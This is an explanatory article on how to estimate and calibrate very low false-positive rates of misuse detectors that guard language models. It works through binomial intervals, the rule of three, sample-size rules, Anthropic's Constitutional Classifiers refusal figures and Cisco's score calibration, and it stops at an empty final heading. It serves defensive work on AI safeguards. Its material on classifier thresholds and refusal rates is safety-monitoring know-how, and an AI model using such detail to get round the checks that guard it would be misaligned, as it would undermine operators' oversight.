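# Estimating very low false-positive rates of misuse detectors from limited benign data

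## What a misuse detector's false-positive rate is, and why one in ten thousand is hard to measure

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores a request to a language model, or a whole exchange between a user and the model, for harmful use, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a chemical weapon. Companies that offer language models to the public run detectors alongside them because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop determined users reliably enough. Almost all requests are harmless, and any detector flags some of them by mistake. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags.

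Operators want a misuse detector's false-positive rate to be very small, for example one harmless request in ten thousand, or 0.01%. It may well be possible to build a detector that good, but it is hard to show that a particular detector meets the target, because at that rate a test set of a few thousand harmless requests will more often than not produce no false positives.

### How a score becomes a flag

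An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses as a baseline a linear probe that averages these sums over all the tokens of a request, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts one large probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

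A separate classifier model works on the text instead. Anthropic fine-tuned its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for this purpose. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, prompting a general Gemini model to judge the request. A model prompted this way returns a decision but no score, so its operator cannot adjust a threshold to trade false alarms against missed attacks.

The operator of a probe or a fine-tuned classifier can adjust its threshold. The detector flags a request if its score exceeds the threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the detection rate. The drop in detection can be large. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector called MULI, which computes its score from the likelihoods that a language model assigns to the possible first tokens of its reply (refusals tend to begin with words like "Sorry").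 On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labeled for toxicity, MULI found 98% of the toxic prompts at a false-positive rate of 10%, 81% at 1%, 43% at 0.1% and 24% at 0.01%. An operator who is unsure of the true rate therefore cannot just raise the threshold to be safe, because the detector would miss more misuse.

Detectors also differ in what happens after a flag. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, which happens for roughly 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to the fine-tuned classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides whether the system refuses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same system, points out that many more false positives are acceptable from the probe than from a detector that refuses outright, because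 a mistake by the probe only uses some extra computing and the user never notices. A target of one in ten thousand makes sense for the stage that blocks users.

### A probability over a stated population

Write S for the score of a request and τ for the threshold. The false-positive rate at that threshold is

FPR(τ) = P(S > τ | the request is benign).

The formula has a definite value only once we specify what "benign" means and which benign requests to count. A benign request is one that the policy in force would allow, and policies differ. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text that a model processes for someone else. The paper treats a query as benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's other rules. A detector of toxic prompts would have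 to treat a toxic query as a positive even if it contained no injection.

The choice of population can matter as much. Some benign requests, called hard negatives, closely resemble misuse. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors on agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools. At the same threshold, one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its false-positive rate on a mixture of the two could be anywhere between those figures, depending on how common the hard negatives are.

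Operators also mind some mistakes more than others. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-positive rate on hard negatives. They reasoned that a detector should almost never flag ordinary traffic, but that an occasional flag on a borderline security question is tolerable.

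Even when the policy and the population are settled, testers can only estimate the true false-positive rate. A tester runs n benign requests through the detector, counts k flags, and reports k/n. Another n requests from the same population could give a different k, even with the same detector. The false-positive rate also differs from the flag rate, which is the share of all requests, including misuse, whose scores exceed the threshold. Operators can measure the flag rate from live traffic without deciding which requests were benign, but each correctly flagged misuse raises the flag rate without changing the false-positive rate.

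### Rare misuse and the base rate

One reason to want a very low rate is that a higher one would mean refusing many harmless users. Hu and colleagues consider even 5% unacceptable for this reason. Jacob and colleagues add that a model provider has a harder task than the developer of a single application, because the provider's traffic includes a vast amount of ordinary chat in which prompt injections are very rare.

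When misuse is rare, most flags can be wrong even at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that a million requests include 10 misuses, and that a detector finds 90% of misuses at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It flags 9 of the misuses and about 100 of the other 999,990 requests, so about 8% of its flags are right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag the same 9 misuses and about 1,000 other requests. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million.

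In general, if a share π of requests is misuse, the detector finds a share d of it, and the false-positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, f has to be tiny too, or the second term in the denominator swamps the first.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about detecting break-ins from computer logs. Its example is a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be true. If the detector caught only 70% of attack records, that figure would fall to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be about 2%, even with perfect detection.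 Axelsson concluded that such systems were limited far more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks.

He worried most that security officers would learn to ignore the alarms. He admitted that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, and he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. The worry also applies to misuse detectors whose flags go to human reviewers or count against a user's account. It applies less to a detector that refuses requests automatically, because no person reviews its flags. For such a detector, the number of harmless users it turns away matters more, and that number depends only on the false-positive rate.

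The share of flags that are wrong depends on π, which is usually a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical behaviour by language models, computes precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, a figure for malicious user queries. With 80,000 misuses in a million requests, the detector in the example above would produce 72,000 correct flags and only 92 wrong ones. Misuse might be that common under a broad policy against any unpleasant request, but surely not under a narrow policy against help with nerve agents.

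Summary measures tend to hide these problems. Many papers report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen benign request. AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.01% make up only one ten-thousandth of that range. The agent detector with the 11.8% and 38.7% rates had an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar gap for a monitor that includes activations, which had an AUROC of 0.935 but a detection rate of only 72% at a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate within 5%, a limit 500 times as high as 0.01%.

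*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) accordingly argues for evaluating detectors at fixed, low false-positive rates. Jacob and colleagues compared detectors at a rate of 0.1%, where theirs found 65% of injections and the best earlier one found 9%. This is far more useful than comparing AUROCs, but it requires the tester to know which score threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.1% or 0.01%.

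### Too few mistakes to count

Suppose that a tester draws n benign requests independently from the right population, and that the detector's true false-positive rate is p. The number of false positives then follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). For small p the variance is practically np, so the standard deviation of the count is about √(np). The standard deviation of the observed fraction, relative to the true rate, is therefore about

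√(np) / np = 1/√(np).

The precision of the measurement depends on the expected number of false positives, and the size of the test set matters only through that number. With p at 0.01%:

| Benign requests (n) | Expected false positives (np) | Relative error, 1/√(np) | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
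| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically zero |

If the true rate is one in 10,000, a tester with 1,000 requests cannot get close to it even by luck, because the count is either zero or at least one, and one in 1,000 is already ten times the true rate. With 10,000 requests, the most likely results are 0, 1 and 2 false positives, which would suggest rates of 0, 0.01% and 0.02%. The estimate only starts to be informative at around 100,000 requests. Reducing the error to 10% takes a million, and someone must have good reason to call each of them benign. A target rate ten times lower would need ten times as many requests.

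If the true false-positive rate is 0.03% but the operator believes it is 0.01%, the detector in the earlier example wrongly flags 300 requests per million, when the operator expected 100. About 3% of its flags are then correct, rather than the expected 8%.

Published test sets are mostly near the top of the table. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which would yield half a false positive on average at a rate of 0.01%. Hu and colleagues report detection at that rate using 4,721 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 5,221 from a second dataset, so the expected count is again about half a false positive in each. A single false positive in 4,721 prompts is a rate of 0.021%. To keep the observed rate at or below 0.01%, the threshold must therefore be set so that no benign prompt is flagged, which means it depends on the highest-scoring benign prompt.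 In ToxicChat that was a request for some risqué lines to use on a partner, which scored 7.92; the next highest scored 7.54. MULI's 24% detection at "0.01%" therefore depends on the score of one prompt. The figure is correct for the test set, but it is very weak evidence about detection at a true false-positive rate of 0.01%.

The example combines two sources of error. One is the shortage of false positives, which would make the rate uncertain even for a threshold fixed in advance. The other is that the operator chooses the threshold from the same scarce benign requests, called a calibration set. At very low target rates, the threshold depends on the few highest scores in this set, and those scores would differ in another sample. A threshold can miss its target even at higher rates. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one threshold with a nominal false-positive rate of 10% turned out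 to have a rate of 11.4%.

The estimate has a further error if the benign traffic a detector sees in use differs from the sample. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, but the users of a particular product may make quite different requests. Axelsson had the same concern about a large military evaluation of intrusion detectors, which used simulated network traffic. He called its resemblance to traffic in the field a crucial question for any false-alarm rate measured there. The formula 1/√(np) does not account for this error, and enlarging the sample from a thousand requests to a million does not reduce it if all of them come from the wrong population.

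## Five thousand Claude conversations: what a small benign sample can show

A false-positive rate is easiest to estimate when the detector's threshold stays fixed throughout the test. Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) this way on 5,000 conversations, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to roughly estimate a rate near 0.4%, but far too small to estimate one near 0.01%.

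### How Anthropic arrived at 0.38%

The system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One read the user's input, and the other read the reply as it appeared and could cut it off. They guarded a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), against requests for chemical-weapons information. Anthropic drew 5,000 conversations at random from the Claude.ai traffic of Free and Pro users and compared the model's refusal rates with and without the classifiers. It needed the baseline without classifiers because safety training already makes the model refuse some requests. The difference of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to 19 conversations.

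Sharma and colleagues used other data to choose the thresholds for the two classifiers. They tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) within three limits on false positives: 0.5% extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a 5% false-positive rate on WildChat's single-turn queries, and 5% extra refusals on OR-Bench, a benchmark for refusals of harmless prompts. Since the Claude.ai sample played no part in this choice, the 19 is a fair count for thresholds fixed in advance. The sample also came from the right population, the product's own users. However, it measures the extra share of conversations refused, which may differ from the false-positive rate on benign requests because a few of the 5,000 conversations may have been real misuse and one conversation can contain many requests.

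The figure is now out of date, as Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the 2026 system. Rates had already fallen a long way before that. An early prototype, whose rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an improved version with the same rules refused about 1.74%. Each improvement made the next rate harder to measure. With 5,000 conversations, the standard error on a rate of 44% is 0.7 percentage points, or about 1.6% of the rate, but with 19 events it is 23% of the rate.

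The paper's chart of refusals has 95% error bars based on a normal approximation. Anthropic's blog post on the paper says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in the 5,000 conversations, but doesn't name a test. An exact calculation gives better intervals than the normal approximation, and whether the increase is significant depends on how one compares the two refusal rates.

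### An exact interval for 19 in 5,000

Suppose for now that the 19 is a plain count of events, and write X for the number of events in n independent conversations when the true rate is p. The chance of seeing k or fewer is

P(X ≤ k | p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations out of n. This chance falls as p rises. At some rate it reaches 2.5%, and any higher rate would make a count as low as k even more surprising. That rate is the upper limit of the interval. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or more has a chance of only 2.5%:

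P(X ≤ k | upper limit) = 0.025
P(X ≥ k | lower limit) = 0.025

Clopper and Pearson published this interval in 1934. Statistical software computes the lower limit as the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 19 in 5,000, the interval runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%. At a true rate of 0.59%, the expected count would be nearly 30, and 2.5% of samples would contain 19 or fewer. At 0.23%, the expected count would be 11.4, and 2.5% of samples would contain 19 or more.

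The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. The whole interval lies below p only when the observed count k is so low that P(X ≤ k | p) is under 2.5%, and all the counts that low have a combined probability under 2.5%. Likewise, the whole interval lies above p less than 2.5% of the time. Because counts are whole numbers, the two tails seldom add up to exactly 5%, so the interval is usually somewhat wider than it needs to be.

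The range from 0.23% to 0.59% corresponds to 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations. The sample does not rule out a rate of 0.5%, the limit that Sharma and colleagues set on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

### Two refusal rates on the same conversations

The 19 is really a difference between two counts. Let b be the number of conversations that only the guarded system refused, and c the number that only the unguarded model refused. Conversations that both refused, or that both answered, cancel out. The difference between the refusal rates and its standard error are then

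difference = (b − c) / n
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Anthropic's result gives b − c, which is 19, but not b + c. If the classifiers judged the replies the unguarded model had already written, they could only add refusals, so b is 19, c is 0, and the interval above is right. If Anthropic generated new replies for the guarded system, c could be larger, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a borderline request on one run and answer it on the next. If b were 119 and c were 100, the difference would still be 0.38 percentage points, but its 95% interval would be plus or minus 0.58 percentage points.

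The matching significance test, the exact form of McNemar's test, uses only the disagreements. If the classifiers made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 19 to 0 would then have a probability of about 4 in a million, counting both directions. A lead of 19 stays significant at the 5% level with up to about 85 disagreements.

An unpaired test treats the two refusal rates as if they came from two separate sets of 5,000 conversations. Its standard error is

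√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n),

which grows with the baseline rate p₁, even though conversations that both systems refuse tell us nothing about the classifiers. If the unguarded model refused 2% of conversations, an unpaired calculation would put the increase at 0.38 points plus or minus 0.57. At any baseline above about 0.8%, it would call the increase insignificant, even if the classifiers had plainly blocked 19 conversations that the model had answered.

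The paper's text gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of disagreements, so a reader cannot check the claim in the post, which could easily have come from an unpaired test. "Not significant" is also a poor summary for an operator, because classifiers that sometimes block a conversation the model would have answered do raise the refusal rate, and the operator needs to know by how much.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues clearly use a paired count. They took 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, of which the unguarded model refused 3.6%. They ran the classifiers on the same inputs and outputs, and counted a block as extra only if the model had not refused. This gave 34 extra blocks, or 3.4% of the queries, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 2.4% to 4.7%.

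Pairing also helps when both systems produce new outputs. In *Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026) compared two ways of choosing settings for a watermark, a statistical signal that a provider hides in a model's text so that it can recognise the text later. They tested both on the same 100 prompts and measured how often the watermark survived a paraphrasing program. The survival rates were 17.0% (interval 12.8% to 21.4%) and 11.6% (8.4% to 15.0%). The paired difference was 5.4 points, and its interval of 0.6 to 10.2 excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap.

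### Where the normal approximation fails

The error bars in *Constitutional Classifiers* come from the textbook formula known as the Wald interval. With p̂ for the observed rate k/n, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 19 in 5,000 this gives 0.21% to 0.55%, which is slightly too low. With fewer events it becomes unreliable, because it computes the standard error from the observed rate. When that rate is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on clinical studies, warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse event has occurred.

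The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but computes the standard error from the candidate rate p. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p. With z = 1.96, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For k = 0 they are 0 and z²/(n + z²), so the interval keeps a sensible width. The three methods give these 95% intervals for a sample of 5,000:

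| Events | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.077% | 0% to 0.074% |
| 1 | −0.019% to 0.059% | 0.004% to 0.113% | 0.001% to 0.111% |
| 4 | 0.002% to 0.158% | 0.031% to 0.206% | 0.022% to 0.205% |
| 19 | 0.209% to 0.551% | 0.243% to 0.593% | 0.229% to 0.593% |

If the true false-positive rate is 0.01%, a sample of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no false positives. The Wald interval is then the single point zero, which excludes the true rate, so the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate in only 39% of samples. The Wilson interval contains it in 91% of samples, and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 98.6%.

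*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the Wald interval can fail abruptly even in larger samples. At a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage (the share of samples in which the interval contains the true rate) rises to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. This happens because the interval's upper limit for a sample with exactly one event is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at n = 592, so the interval misses the true rate in every such sample.

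Textbooks usually advise using the Wald interval only if a condition such as np ≥ 5 or np ≥ 10 holds. Brown and colleagues examined 11 popular texts and found such advice unreliable. Even when np(1 − p) is at least 10, the worst-case coverage in large samples is no better than 92.6%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative, the Jeffreys interval, for samples of up to 40, and Agresti and Coull's simple adjustment of the Wald interval for larger ones. Their recommendations do not include the Clopper-Pearson interval.

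Their advice suits someone who wants the shortest interval with average coverage close to 95%. An operator who claims that a detector meets a safety target has more reason to accept a wider Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage. When the true rate is near zero, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below 95%. With 5,000 requests and a true rate just under 0.0035%, it is about 84%.

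### No false positives in 5,000

At the target rate of 0.01%, a detector would produce an average of only 0.5 false positives on 5,000 benign requests. The best possible result is zero false positives, so we need to work out what that result would establish.

If the true rate is p, all n requests pass without a flag with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

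(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996
p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known among doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and give it for samples of more than 30.

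With n at 5,000, the bound is 0.06%, six times the target. (The table above gives 0.074% for the same result because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on the upper side.) So even if the detector flags none of the 5,000 requests, its false-positive rate could still be 600 per million, when the operator wanted at most 100.

Showing that a detector misses a false-positive target takes much less data than showing that it meets one. If the true rate were 0.01%, three or more false positives would appear in only 1.4% of samples of 5,000. A tester who sees three can therefore reject the claim that the detector meets that target. With 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample, that system's rate was far above 0.01%, whatever the exact rate was.

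The bound of 0.06% is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, and an operator who uses it in later calculations as the likely rate can make bad decisions. Suppose one detector had no false positives in 5,000 requests and another had 20 in 50,000. Their 95% upper bounds are 0.060% and 0.058%, so an operator comparing bounds would choose the second detector. But the second detector's observed rate is 0.04%, and a detector with that rate would have no false positives in 5,000 requests only about 14% of the time. The first detector is probably better, and its bound is high mainly because it was tested on fewer requests.

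*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor decisions later. It recommends Bayesian estimates that use other available knowledge, which for a detector might include results for an earlier version. It also warns that priors meant to express no information can conflict. This is a serious problem here because the choice between two such priors would determine whether the detector appears to meet its target. After zero false positives in 5,000 conversations, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 0.02%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.01%.

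### How many requests a test at one in ten thousand needs

Turning the rule of three around gives the smallest test that can show a rate below 0.01%. It needs 3/0.0001, or about 30,000 benign requests, and not one false positive among them. If the tester allows up to c false positives, the required expected count m at the limit solves

e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᶜ/c!) = 0.05,

and the sample size is m/0.0001. For c = 1, m is 4.74 and the test needs about 47,400 requests. For c = 2 it needs about 63,000. In every case, a detector with a true rate of exactly 0.01% passes only 5% of the time.

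At these sample sizes, passing is evidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below the limit, but a good detector may still fail. If its true rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it will produce 1.5 false positives on average in 30,000 requests and has only a 22% chance of producing none.

| False positives allowed | Benign requests | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.005% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.001% |
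|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | over 99% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 82% | over 99% |

To give a detector whose false-positive rate is half the limit an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 194,000 requests and must allow 12 false positives. With only 11 allowed, the chance is just under 80%. A detector with a rate one-tenth of the limit needs far fewer requests, and has a 92% chance of passing with 47,400. The way to pass with the fewest requests is therefore to build a detector with a false-positive rate well below the limit, if the loss in detection is acceptable.

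The tester must choose a row of the table before looking at the results. Suppose the tester instead starts with 30,000 requests, extends the sample to 47,400 after one false positive, and extends it to 63,000 after a second. Each extension gives a bad detector another chance to pass. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.01% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

All of these numbers also hold only if the requests are independent. A tester who is short of data may take many requests from each user or have a model paraphrase existing ones, but these add less information than the same number of independent requests. The watermark study had this problem in its paraphrasing test, which produced 500 attacked texts from 100 prompts. Aremu and colleagues handled it by computing intervals that keep the five attacks on each prompt together. For the 17.0% survival rate, the interval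 is about as wide as 290 independent texts would give. False positives may cluster more strongly, since a user whose legitimate work looks like misuse can set off a detector repeatedly.

### False positives among 5,000 unwatermarked texts

Aremu and colleagues also report false-positive rates in a way that publishers of misuse detectors could copy. A false positive in their study is an unwatermarked text that the detector flags. They set each detector's thresholds on 5,000 natural texts, aiming for rates of 1% and 0.1%, and then counted flags on another 5,000 unwatermarked texts. They report every observed rate with its threshold and a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

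At the 1% target, the observed rates ranged from 0.88% to 1.14%, and a typical interval ran from 0.78% to 1.36%. At the 0.1% target, they ranged from 0.08% (4 flags in 5,000, with an interval from 0.022% to 0.205%) to 0.18% (9 flags, with an interval from 0.082% to 0.341%). The same number of texts therefore estimates the 1% rate to within about a third but leaves the 0.1% rate uncertain by a factor of two or more in either direction. Every interval includes its target, but this is weak evidence that the true rate is near 0.1%, because every interval at that target also includes 0.2%.

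The paper notes that meeting its requirement of a false-positive rate of at most 1% does not establish a rate of 0.1%. It also calls the intervals descriptive, because the paper's system had already received feedback from the test texts while choosing watermark settings, and it says that an independent assessment would need fresh texts. A Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage is guaranteed only if the detector was chosen without looking at the test data. The interval also treats the threshold as fixed, although a different set of 5,000 natural texts would have produced a different one.

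## Cisco's score calibration: setting a threshold from benign scores

An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.01% has to find the threshold that produces it, usually by scoring a calibration set of benign requests. In July 2026 Cisco, which sells detectors for attacks on language models, released a method for this step that converts a detector's raw scores into calibrated scores, each corresponding to a fixed false-positive rate. The method is simple and useful, but it cannot make up for a shortage of benign requests.

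### A score that stands for a false-positive rate

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform Cisco built to release new protections quickly. Cisco retrains its detectors often because attackers keep changing their methods, and retraining shifts the raw scores. If a score of 0.9 meant a false-positive rate of 0.01% in one version and 0.05% in the next, a customer who blocks everything above 0.9 would block five times as many harmless requests after the update. Cisco's blog post about its calibration method, *consistent security model deployment with fpr calibration*, gives the example of a customer who chose to block about 1 request in 1,000 and might get 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000 after an update.

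Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, avoids this by fixing what each calibrated score means:

| Calibrated score | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

Between these points, the calibrated score changes linearly with the logarithm of the rate, so 0.60 corresponds to about 0.03%. A customer who blocks above 0.70 can keep that rule through every update.

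Cisco refits the conversion for each new version of a detector. It runs the detector on n benign requests, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and assigns the k-th highest score a false-positive rate of roughly k/n. Joining these points gives a first curve, which maps any false-positive rate to a raw threshold. Cisco uses it to find the thresholds for about 10,000 rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and pairs each threshold with the calibrated score for its rate. A second curve through these pairs converts raw scores into calibrated ones. Cisco ships only the second curve with the detector, in a file that stayed under 200 KB even when Berlin used 10 million benign scores.

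The procedure uses no examples of misuse, because a false-positive rate depends only on benign requests. Berlin argues that benign traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, while attacks are rare and change quickly. The drawback is that a calibrated score doesn't give the probability that a request is misuse, which would also require the base rate. The score doesn't measure detection either, so a detector that missed nearly every attack could have perfectly calibrated scores.

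If a customer blocks a request when either of two detectors flags it, and each detector has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the combined rate can be as high as 0.02%. Cisco therefore advises measuring such combinations separately.

### The 16/p rule

Berlin also gives a rule for how many benign requests an operator needs. For a fixed threshold with a true false-positive rate of p, the relative standard error is 1/√(np), as before, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the observed rate. To estimate p to within a relative error of r, the operator therefore needs

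2/√(np) = r
n = 4/(r²p).

A margin of plus or minus 50% (r = 0.5) requires n = 16/p, which is 160,000 benign requests at a target of 0.01%. A margin of plus or minus 25% requires 640,000, and plus or minus 10% requires 4 million.

A sample of 16/p requests contains 16 false positives on average, whatever p is. The rule uses a normal approximation. Berlin recommends the exact Clopper-Pearson interval for reporting a result.

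### The true rate at the k-th highest score

The 16/p rule treats the threshold as fixed in advance, but a calibration procedure picks it from the data. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the k-th highest of n benign scores. We can replace each score with the share of all benign requests that would score higher. If the scores are continuous and independent, these shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, no matter how the detector works. The true false-positive rate at the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n uniform numbers, so it follows a Beta distribution:

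FPR(τ) ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)
mean = k/(n + 1)
standard deviation ≈ √k/n.

The standard deviation is about 1/√k of the mean. As with a fixed threshold, the precision depends on the number of benign requests in the tail and hardly at all on the rest of the sample. For a target of 0.01%, the natural choice is to set k to n/10,000:

| Benign requests (n) | Rank of the threshold (k) | 95% range of the true rate | Chance it exceeds 0.01% | Chance it exceeds 0.02% |
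|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.037% | 37% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% to 0.017% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 160,000 | 16 | 0.006% to 0.015% | 47% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.008% to 0.012% | 49% | practically zero |

With 10,000 requests, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of more than 100. With 160,000, the range is close to the ±50% that Berlin's rule gives. A larger calibration set makes a big overshoot very unlikely, but the chance of some overshoot stays near one half because the operator aims at the target rather than below it.

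Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, stress that an operator draws only one calibration set and must use the threshold it gives. A guarantee that holds on average over many calibration sets may not hold for that threshold. They also show that the Beta distribution no longer holds exactly when calibration scores depend on each other. Many similar requests from the same user would create this dependence, and the true range would usually be wider than the one in the table.

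The Beta distribution also explains a small correction in Cisco's method. The average true rate at the k-th highest score is k/(n + 1), slightly less than k/n. By default, Berlin instead approximates the median as (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), with a separate formula for the highest and lowest scores. For the highest of 10,000 scores, the median is 0.0069%. The true rate is above the median for half of all calibration sets, so a customer who sets a threshold at 0.70 has about an even chance of a false-positive rate above 0.01%.

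The correction matters little except at the very top of the sample. At the 50th highest of 50,000 scores, it changes the estimate by 0.6%, while the sampling error is about ±28%. Berlin says that only more benign data can reduce the sampling error.

### The validation on credit-card fraud

Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. He trained a logistic regression on 30% of the data to detect fraud, fitted the calibration on 59,706 of the remaining legitimate transactions, and measured false-positive rates on another 139,315.

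| Target rate | Observed rate | Reported relative error | Standard error expected from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% | 49% |

The last column is not in the paper. It combines the uncertainty in the threshold with the uncertainty in the test. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that an observed rate varies more than the Beta distribution implies, because the test set is finite too. If the threshold is at about the k-th highest calibration score and the test set has m benign cases, the relative standard error at a low rate p is about

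√(1/k + 1/(mp)).

At 0.01%, k is about 6 and mp is about 14, which gives 49%.

The result at 0.01% was therefore lucky. The detector flagged 13 legitimate transactions, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true rate is 0.0050% to 0.0160%. With these sample sizes, anything from 4 to 30 flags would have been unsurprising, and the chance of an error of 7.2% or less was only about one in six. The method may well work as intended, but a repeat with new data would probably miss the 0.01% target by much more. Cisco's post concludes that a model can be calibrated very accurately as long as benign traffic stays fairly constant, which the data support at 1% and 10% but not at 0.01%.

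Credit-card transactions also differ from language-model traffic. Chatbot requests vary far more in length and subject, and it is often debatable whether one is benign. The calibration and test transactions came from the same dataset, so the test couldn't show what happens when benign behaviour changes. The test also used only one trained detector, although the method is meant to keep thresholds stable when detectors change. This gap is less serious because Cisco calibrates each version from scratch and the statistics are the same each time.

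### Choosing a threshold with a stated confidence

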